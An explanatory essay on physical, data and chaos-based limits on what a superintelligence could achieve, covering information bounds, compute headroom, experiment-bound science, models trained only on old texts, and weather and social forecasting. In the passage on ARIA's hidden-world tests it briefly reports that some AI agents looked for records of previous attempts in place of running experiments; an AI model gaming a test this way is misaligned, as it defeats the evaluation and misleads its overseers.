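In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information fits into a region of space:

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

I is the number of bits, R is the radius of the enclosing sphere, E is the total energy inside it, including mass, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, compared with the 8 × 10¹² bits that a one-terabyte drive holds.

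In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein traces the bound to a thought experiment in which someone drops an object into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view, but its energy makes the black hole larger, and a black hole's entropy grows with its surface area. If the object held more information than the bound allows, the total entropy would fall, which physicists believe never happens. The bound holds for complete, isolated objects with weak gravity. Several proposed exceptions failed because they left out part of the energy, such as the energy of the container's walls.

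No engineer will come near this limit. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could hold only about 2 × 10³¹ bits, even if it ran as a fireball. The limit matters because it means a finite machine has finite memory and can't store a separate record of each of infinitely many truths. A short program can generate infinitely many facts, such as which numbers are even, but Turing's proof shows that no program can generate every truth.

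### The speed of light

No signal travels faster than light, so a signal between two parts of a computer takes at least d/c seconds, where d is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 chip runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, and light covers 16 centimetres in one cycle. Light takes more than 6,000 cycles to cross a data centre one kilometre wide, and about 120 million to reach the other side of the world, 20,000 kilometres away along the surface.

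Builders can keep adding machines, but the parts of a larger computer have to work more independently. A planet-sized computer would suit separate attempts at a problem. It would run a series of steps more slowly than a smaller computer if each step needed a result from a distant part of the machine.

### Moving data

Moving data also takes energy and time over much shorter distances. In figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as one operation. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) notes that wires and the amplifiers along them already used 30 to 60 percent of a conventional chip's energy.

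Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, often limits speed as well. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on one H100 chip, which can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The chip must read all the parameters to write each token, which takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, so with a single user the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. An operator can serve hundreds of users each time the chip reads the parameters, but this doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

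In training, many chips each process part of a batch of text, exchange their results and adjust the model before the next step. Sending text to the chips takes less than a megabyte per second, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026), but the exchanges between chips can exceed the network's capacity. Adding chips leaves each with less calculation per step, but the exchange does not shrink in proportion. Larger batches help only up to a point, after which the extra text in each batch does little to improve the model.

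*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates when data movement becomes a problem for chips like the H100 and the training methods of the time. Above 10²⁸ FLOP, it leaves more of the hardware idle, and above 10³¹ FLOP, unavoidable delays make training infeasible. Colossus 2 could reach the first threshold in 40 days at its theoretical peak. If training compute grows fourfold a year, training runs would reach the second threshold five years after the first. Much larger batches, or networks with a tenth of the delay, could raise the limit by at least a few orders of magnitude.

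### Electricity and factories

If the power of the largest AI data centre kept doubling every seven months, in five years a single site would need about as much electricity as the whole United States uses now. Power companies can't expand at that rate, so this growth will have to slow.

The price of electricity also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 chip cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if manufacturers gave chips away, computing would become only 11 times cheaper, unless the chips also did more work per joule.

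Chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. If an AI system designed a much better chip in a week, its owner would still have to wait for factories and equipment that could make it.

### How much room remains

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much each source of growth could still add to effective compute. They ignore regulation and other human constraints, and warn that their note is rough and that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

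| Source of growth | Remaining room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 (range 9 to 17) |
| Chip technology of the current kind | about 2 |
| Chip technology up to Landauer's limit | about 6 |
| Chip production, using sunlight on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | another 9 |

Better software alone could therefore increase effective compute by 13 orders of magnitude. Adding the best non-reversible chips could bring the total increase to 19 orders of magnitude. Powering those chips with the sunlight that reaches Earth could bring it to 24, and using the Sun's entire output could bring it to 33.

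The software figure has the weakest basis. The note puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumed, in February 2025, that OpenAI's future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful in both, the brain learns 100,000 times more efficiently, or five orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues add 4 to 12 more, based on judgement rather than measurement, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible way to learn. The first five are also doubtful, because the gap between GPT-6 and the brain may be smaller than the note assumes. Colossus 2 would need 13 months at its theoretical peak to perform 10²⁹ FLOP, so OpenAI may well have used less for GPT-6. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which over 30 years comes to ten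 times the note's figure for human learning.

Ho and colleagues estimated the efficiency limit of current chip technology by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. They see an even chance that efficiency will stop improving before it reaches 207 times the H100's level, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency continues to double every 2.7 years, as it has in recent decades, chips will reach 207 times the H100's level in about 21 years. The estimate leaves out reversible circuits, optical connections and chips that calculate inside their memory, so a new kind of hardware could exceed it.

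For chip production, the note assumes that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and could use 100 times that share. It also assumes that solar power could raise the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold. That increase would take roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it is a physical limit rather than a plausible plan. Using all the Sun's energy would require surrounding the Sun with collectors, which Genewein and colleagues list among the feats that even a superintelligence might not manage.

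### Where the ceiling lies

Computing power cannot grow forever on a finite supply of energy and matter, but the limit does not have to be anywhere near human ability. The speed of light limits aircraft too, and they fly much faster than any bird. Ord similarly points out that a growth curve that must eventually flatten may do so many orders of magnitude above where it began.

The brain obeys the same physical laws as a computer, so its performance sets a minimum for what is physically possible. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* puts the brain's power at about 10 watts and concludes that physics does not forbid a device that matches it, though going far beyond it on conventional digital computers would take a lot of energy. A gigawatt could power 100 million machines as efficient as the brain. At Landauer's limit, with ten erasures per calculation, 10 watts would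 allow about 35,000 times as many calculations as the brain performs. The speed of light also allows much faster signals than the brain's. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, so a signal needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time.

But these comparisons measure calculation, not ability. Colossus 2 can already perform as many calculations as 290,000 brains by the same count, yet none of the six models in Epoch AI's November test met the standard for one employee. More calculation may also add little when the method is poor. Even 33 orders of magnitude more computing power, the note's largest estimate, would let a program that tries every combination in 3-SAT handle only about 110 more variables.

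## Knowledge that requires observation and experiment

The conditions of a 3-SAT problem already determine the answer, and a computer only has to find it. Many facts about the world can't be calculated from what is already known. If nobody has ever taken a drug, and existing knowledge doesn't settle whether it damages the liver, someone has to test the drug and wait for the result. How much this limits a superintelligence depends on how many open questions are of this kind, and how many a better reasoner could answer from existing data.

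### What data can and cannot decide

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change someone's confidence in two competing hypotheses:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under hypothesis 1 / probability of the data under hypothesis 2)

Suppose a scientist considers hypothesis 1 three times as likely as hypothesis 2. If the data are twice as probable under hypothesis 1 as under hypothesis 2, the odds rise from 3:1 to 6:1. If the data are equally probable under both hypotheses, the odds stay at 3:1, however long a computer analyzes the data.

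Physicists once had to choose between two theories that their measurements could not separate. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel times of light in two perpendicular directions. They expected the times to differ because they thought the Earth was moving through an invisible medium called the ether, but they found no difference. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become slightly shorter, which hides the effect. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 did without the ether. Lorentz's finished theory predicted the same results as Einstein's for experiments of this kind, so no analysis of the measurements could show which was right. Most physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory because it needed fewer assumptions, which affects how probable a theory is before the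 data are considered.

More computing power can still change the estimate of how likely a hypothesis is when nobody has worked out what it predicts. Working out which observations a theory makes likely may take years of calculation. Once that is done, only new observations can change the estimate.

Information theory has a general version of this limit, called the data-processing inequality. Processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source, so extra compute can bring a system closer to the limit but not past it. Suppose a blurred photograph of a car makes a 3 on its number plate look exactly like an 8. An AI program can produce a sharp picture, but it will choose the digit from patterns in its training data, because the photograph no longer contains the information needed to tell the two apart. By contrast, a letter encrypted with a short key still contains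 the message, and someone with enough compute could recover it.

### A medical trial

Suppose that 10 percent of patients on the usual treatment have a heart attack within a year, and that a new drug lowers the rate to 8 percent. In two groups of 100 patients, doctors would expect ten heart attacks and eight, but chance alone often changes the difference by four or more. Researchers usually want no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. The number of patients they need in each group is then about:

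n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two event rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 and 80 percent standards. For rates of 10 and 8 percent, each group needs about 3,200 patients.

| Rate with the usual treatment | Rate with the new drug | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | about 13,500 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
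| 10% | 2% | about 130 |

Hospital records can't simply replace the trial, even if millions of patients have already taken the drug. Doctors often give a drug to their sickest patients. If those patients then do badly, the same records can fit two explanations, that the drug harmed them or that they were more ill to begin with. Researchers assign treatments at random so that the two explanations predict different results.

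Waiting times, such as the five-year follow-up in Pinker's example, are harder to reduce than patient numbers. To observe five-year survival directly, researchers must wait five years after the last patient joins. They can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but only after long studies have established that the sign predicts survival.

### Deutsch's argument about hardware

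The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, applied this reasoning to self-improving AI in a 2023 dialogue with Pinker, which the podcaster Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker repeated his point about testing ideas against the world, and Deutsch agreed. Deutsch said the idea of runaway self-improvement comes from the belief that a machine could improve its own hardware. That would require science, and Deutsch said that "these experiments can't be done instantaneously, no matter how fast it thinks".

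Deutsch argues that machines can think, because a universal computer can perform any computation that a brain or other physical object can. Some program would therefore match human thought, but he thinks a large computer lacks the knowledge needed to write that program.

He also argues that nobody can tell in advance which knowledge a problem will require. In 1900, when physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, nobody would have studied the uranium atom to find a new source of electricity. A machine that could not consider uranium would never have invented nuclear power, however much it improved the steam engine. The chemists who discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split were trying to produce heavier elements. A system that gathered only data it already knew to be relevant could miss such discoveries.

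The argument implies a limit on how fast hardware can improve, but not on how good it can eventually become. It applies less to software, because an AI system can test software on the computer it already has. But Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

### *That Alien Message*

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is a well-known reply to arguments of this kind. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries about one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received a grid of 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. A second grid arrives ten years later. By the third, physicists have worked out much of the physics of another universe, which has five dimensions, from the equivalent of three frames of film. They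 later learn that the senders are slow-witted beings who thought they were teaching humans a first word.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence, a machine that thinks much faster and better than people, could watch a falling apple through a webcam and would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that data limit how much it could learn. On average, one bit of data can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and repeated data add nothing. But he thinks that people, including Einstein, have come nowhere near this limit.

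The computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that the apple video lacks the necessary information. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on each apple several billion times as hard. The video shows both apples falling at the same rate and not moving towards each other, which is, if anything, evidence against attraction between masses. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the system would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in view. It would be simpler to assume that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

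Extra frames soon stop helping because they repeat what earlier frames showed. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment in the 1790s to measure the attraction between metal balls. For an apple that falls one metre, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by at most about a billionth of a metre, while a webcam pixel covers perhaps a millimetre. Both theories predict the same video, so under Bayes' rule the video doesn't change their relative odds. titotal adds that the reply's example pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory.

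titotal shows that a video can't establish general relativity, but Yudkowsky claimed only that a superintelligence would consider it. The spaceship explanation even supports him a little. Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration, and a falling apple could suggest this to a good enough reasoner. Thinking of a theory early is useful because it tells people what to measure. But the story is not evidence of how much real data contain, since its author decided what the grids would reveal. Even in the story, people learn a great deal later on by reading the results of the aliens' own experiments.

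### What existing data already contained

Protein structure prediction is a case where better analysis extracted far more from existing data. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. The order of the amino acids mostly determines the shape, but for decades nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the order, and measuring a single shape could take a laboratory months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories measure them.

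AlphaFold compared the genes of related species, because two positions in a protein's chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch when the protein folds. It also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for each structure used in training.

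AlphaFold would have had far less to learn from without the measured protein structures. The organisers of a prediction contest also needed new, unpublished measurements to find out whether it worked. Researchers cannot tell from a protein's shape alone whether blocking that protein will help a patient, so they still need experiments on cells and animals, and then clinical trials.

Historical archives may hold similar unused information. Humphries (2026) reports in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that OpenAI's model can research an open historical problem from start to finish. The historian Breen (2026) thinks, in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, that such models do best when experts have already identified the problem, the sources are digital and someone can clearly confirm or refute the answer. If the only evidence is a letter that nobody has scanned, an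 archivist has to find it before a model can use it.

### Fewer experiments, and more at once

A better reasoner could also learn more from each experiment. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, and each test takes a week. A laboratory that tests one compound at a time will need about ten years on average. If it instead mixes half the compounds in one dish, the result shows which half contains the right one. The laboratory can then keep halving the remaining group each week and finish in ten weeks total.

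With more planning, the researchers can find the right compound in only one week. They number the compounds from 0 to 1,023 as ten-digit binary numbers, prepare a dish for each digit position, and add each compound to the dishes that correspond to the 1s in its number. A week later, the dishes in which the bacteria have died show where the 1s are in the right compound's number. No plan could guarantee an answer with fewer than ten such tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. The tests also still take a week. In practice, the savings are smaller because compounds may interfere with each other and tests sometimes give wrong results.

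Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. Ten such six-month experiments take five years, no matter how many laboratories are available.

Sometimes a simulation can replace the experiment. Engineers know the equations for air flowing over a wing, so more compute lets them test more designs without building them. More compute would also help in much of chemistry, where physicists know the basic equations but can solve them accurately only for small groups of atoms. But a simulation can't reveal effects that its designers left out of the equations. Genewein and colleagues add that nobody can simulate a new organism precisely enough over long periods.

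### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks how much each addition to intelligence would help if nothing else changed, which economists call a marginal return. An air force with many pilots and few planes gains little from hiring another pilot. Similarly, a laboratory with brilliant researchers may gain little from making them even smarter if something else limits its progress.

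Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems that are inherently hard to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose among them. A superintelligence might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some of these limits weaken with time because intelligent researchers can invent faster methods, such as replacing tests on animals with tests on cells.

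Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, because a small number of people make most of them and many could have been made years earlier. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because researchers have to repeat some experiments several times and each run takes a minimum amount of time.

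Amodei says his tenfold figure is a guess. Amdahl's law would give the same figure if a tenth of the work were waiting that nobody could shorten, but he does not measure that share. His main example, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, supports both sides. He notes that scientists had known about the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Some of that time went into finding out what the system did. In 2005 Francisco Mojica inferred from DNA sequences that it protects bacteria against viruses, an inference a better analyst might have made sooner. Experiments confirmed this in the laboratory in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012.

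Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work. The table of trial sizes supports him. A trial of a drug that cuts the event rate from 10 percent to 2 percent needs 24 times fewer patients than a trial of one that cuts it to 8 percent. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months. But a very effective drug can still have a rare side effect. If it harms one patient in 10,000, researchers need to follow about 30,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If the harm appears only after ten years, they need to follow patients for that long to see it.

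### The abstraction barrier

AI systems that learn from human writing may also lack the concepts that a discovery requires. Genewein and colleagues call this possible obstacle the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force from experience of the physical world and then wrote about them, while current models learn the finished concepts from the text. Lerchner argues that computation can't produce basic new concepts without an agent that has experiences and connects symbols to physical reality.

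The report illustrates this with a thought experiment in which developers train a model on as much text as a modern one, but all the scientific content dates from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues consider it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because its training text would not cover calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

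They are probably right, but the model in their example would lack both Newton's concepts and two centuries of measurements, including the small irregularity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. A brilliant person with only the same books would probably fail too. A fairer test would give a model everything scientists knew just before a discovery and ask it to make that discovery.

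Even if the barrier is real, it may not stop progress, because large groups of AI systems could still achieve far more than any one of them. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that systems could learn concepts from sensors and their own experiments. Progress in those areas would then depend on how fast experiments can run.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a paper by a Google DeepMind researcher, makes a related argument about Einstein. He had too few observations to find general relativity by induction, which finds rules in many examples. Nor could he deduce the theory's premises, because deduction only draws conclusions from premises already given. Zahavy calls the missing step abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and argues that language models are structurally unable to perform it. The argument is theoretical, and a sceptic could reply that Einstein, too, combined existing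 ideas, including Riemann's geometry of curved spaces.

Two physics experiments show how much a program's ability to find laws depends on the form of its data. Deccan Herald describes a program by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark that received data generated from 100 equations in a famous physics textbook and recovered all of them. It searched for formulas in data that already listed the right quantities, such as mass and distance. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues instead gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that the model produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. Better prediction does not guarantee that a model has found the simple law behind the data.

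*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) examines how models go beyond their training data. Models from two families made more discoveries when more of the facts in that data appeared only once. But a statement missing from the data may be a discovery or simply false, so someone still has to test it.

### Models that have read only old texts

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version of this test, in which an AI system has to rediscover known scientific breakthroughs independently.

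An ordinary model can't take such a test because it was trained on text about the discoveries. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably work. Hiding the names may not solve the problem either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did, instead of patching the old theory. The model was right in 87 percent of 60 trials when it saw the original names, and in 48 percent when the researchers replaced them, which is no better than guessing. Even with the names replaced, it scored 100 percent on relativity because it could recognise the formula. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell, from 83 to 25 percent, on two cases the researchers had constructed.

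Several groups have therefore trained new models on old texts alone. The independent researcher Michael Hla used texts from before 1900. According to his model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one version has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text, then trained further on physics. Zhang reports that Hla gave the model descriptions of experimental results such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its attempts failed. It mainly imitated the language of old physics texts.

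In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether it could learn to write Python, a programming language from the 1990s, from a few examples. Even with 100 attempts per problem, it solved only a small share of the problems, and its solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, it was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Performance improved slowly as models got larger.

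Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult because libraries record wrong dates and modern editors add introductions to old books. talkie, for example, had learned about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, since a correct answer about a later event suggests that the training text mentioned it. Another check measures the increase in a model's prediction error on accounts of later years, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026) found the same increase in models of old Chinese text whether or not their data ended in 1840. Leaks also occur in simulated worlds. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, asks AI agents to work out a hidden world's rules by experiment, but in early runs some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead.

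These failures are weak evidence of what larger models could do. Training talkie took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Colossus 2 could perform that many in seven seconds at its theoretical peak. The scanned text is also full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on copies typed by people, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. They expect to collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Developers may never find enough text from before 1911 to train a model like those of 2026 in the way those models were trained.

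A model that passed Hassabis's test would have found the right hypothesis. In 1915 Einstein could check his theory against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had already measured, but they could not test his prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight until the solar eclipse of 1919.

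## Predicting chaotic and social systems

Astronomers knew the date of the 1919 eclipse many years in advance, but nobody could have known even a month ahead whether clouds would hide it. The Moon and the clouds obey the same laws of motion, but a small error in a forecast grows much faster for clouds, and this limits what even a superintelligence could predict.

### How long a forecast lasts

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster starts with an error of e₀ and errors double every τ days, the error after t days is e₀ × 2^(t/τ). The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, which happens after

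T = τ × log₂(E/e₀)

In a chaotic system, measuring the starting point twice as precisely extends a forecast by the time it takes an error to double, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by only about ten of these doubling times. Heninger and Johnson (2023) therefore conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that the length of a forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of measurement.

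Laplace's demon avoided this problem because its data were perfect, so e₀ was zero and T was infinite. Real instruments always leave some error, and using a faster computer to calculate with more decimal places doesn't make the measurements more precise.

A chaotic system can be predictable for a long time if small errors grow slowly. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but small errors in calculating them take millions of years to become large, so astronomers can reliably predict eclipses centuries ahead.

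### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, calculated how quickly chaos makes the ball's path unpredictable in a simplified game of pinball. Three disks with a radius of 2 centimetres stand in a triangle, with gaps of at least 5 centimetres between them. The ball moves without friction, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

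Suppose that two balls travel side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance d apart.

1. Because the disk is curved, the balls hit it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The angle between these directions is at least d/R.
2. Each ball leaves the surface at the angle at which it arrived. This doubles the difference, so the two paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R.
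3. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is five times d.

After N bounces, the distance between the balls is at least 5^N × d. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, and 12 bounces turn an error of that size into one of at least 2.4 centimetres. If one ball were then heading for the centre of a disk, the other would miss the disk completely. Starting a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only about four bounces, because 5^4.3 is about 1,000.

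For a steel ball of 80 grams moving at one metre per second, the uncertainty principle allows a starting error roughly ten million times smaller than the width of an atom, which Heninger treats as the quantum limit. That extra precision would add only about ten bounces to the prediction, and air currents and vibrations in the table would ruin the prediction much earlier. The rules of the game are simple geometry, so a more intelligent player has nothing further to work out.

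### The limit on weather forecasts

Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the same place predict the weather better. Meteorologists usually put the theoretical limit at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

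In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a firm limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to the larger features. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less time to the forecast than the one before, and even endless improvements would add only a limited number of days. Researchers call this the butterfly effect. It is worse for forecasters than the pinball example, where each improvement adds the same number of bounces.

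AI weather models learn from about 40 years of weather records instead of solving the equations for moving air. On many measures they beat the best physics-based models, and they need far less compute. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past records would take about 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate was for a program that looks for past days closely resembling today. Neural networks instead learn general patterns, and can apply what happened in one region to another. Calculated limits of this kind may apply only to the method they were calculated for.

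But these models have not extended the range of useful forecasts very far. Forecasters often call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal weather correlate with the actual ones at 0.6 or higher. By that standard, a model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained was useful for 9.1 days, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather for 9.3 days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that errors in several AI models double every 33 to 37 hours, much as they do in physics-based models, and start to level off after about eight days.

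AI weather models also lack the butterfly effect, apparently because their training data leave out small, fast features. Pangu-Weather has versions that forecast in steps of 24 hours or one hour. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the one-hour version continuously, small errors grew more like they do in physics-based simulations, but the forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Some of this loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. But the researchers saw the same pattern in a simplified mathematical atmosphere, where models trained on every detail forecast the large features about seven times worse than models trained without the small ones. A model that ignores small features can still learn their average effect, and it avoids the errors that come from predicting them.

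Vonich and Hakim argue that the atmosphere may be predictable for longer than two weeks. They ran Google DeepMind's model GraphCast from the weather recorded on days in 2020, compared its forecasts with what happened next, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 percent. With more precise arithmetic, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

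This method can't produce real forecasts, because it requires knowing the later weather. Part of the adjustment seems to have corrected GraphCast's own faults, because the same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error at four days by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. The experiment suggests that starting conditions good enough for a four-week forecast may exist, but nobody knows how to find them in time.

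Beyond the limit, forecasters can still predict general patterns in the weather. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Knowing these patterns may be enough for an insurer or a dam builder. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, though in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably.

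### When people react to forecasts

A forecast about people, unlike a weather forecast, can affect the outcome it predicts. If a traffic service predicts a jam, drivers may choose other roads and prevent it. If analysts predict that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

A forecaster can sometimes account for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose a town predicts that x percent of its residents will visit the beach, and 90 − x/2 percent come because people avoid crowds. A prediction of 80 percent would be wrong, because only 50 percent would come, but a prediction of 60 percent would be correct. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast of this kind can be correct as long as people's response does not jump as the forecast changes.

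No published yes-or-no forecast of a person's choice can be correct if that person is determined to do the opposite. A commuter who drives whenever the forecast is "train" and takes the train whenever it is "car" behaves like the program D in Turing's proof. More compute would not help the forecaster, but keeping the forecast secret would.

Trading on a pattern in market prices tends to remove it. If traders learn that a share will rise tomorrow, they buy it today, and the price rises at once. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes markets as "anti-inductive" for this reason. An AI system that discovers a pattern can profit from it only until its rivals discover it too.

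Brains may also be partly chaotic. Heninger notes that errors in predicting chaotic neurons typically grow within less than a second, so even an extremely accurate copy of a brain would soon differ from the original in detail. But most people who went to work today will go again tomorrow, so chaos in neurons does not make all behaviour unpredictable. Researchers have to measure how much of it is unpredictable.

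### A test on thousands of families

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues measured this for individual lives in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results they published in 2020. They used a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. They gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about 4,242 families, from each child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted.

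Each team could train its models on the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen. The score, called R², is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that a typical error is only 11 percent smaller than the error from guessing the average.

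The best models were also only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables, including the mother's education and the same outcome at an earlier age. About 2,100 families is a small training set for so many variables, and the interviews must have missed a great deal, so richer data might make lives more predictable. But since the complex methods improved so little on the formula, more calculation on the same data would probably not have helped much.

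### AI systems against expert forecasters

Recent forecasting contests cover elections, wars, prices and other public events. Organisers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25. Even an ideal forecaster can't always reach zero. On questions where all the available evidence supports a probability of 70 percent, the best possible average score is 0.21.

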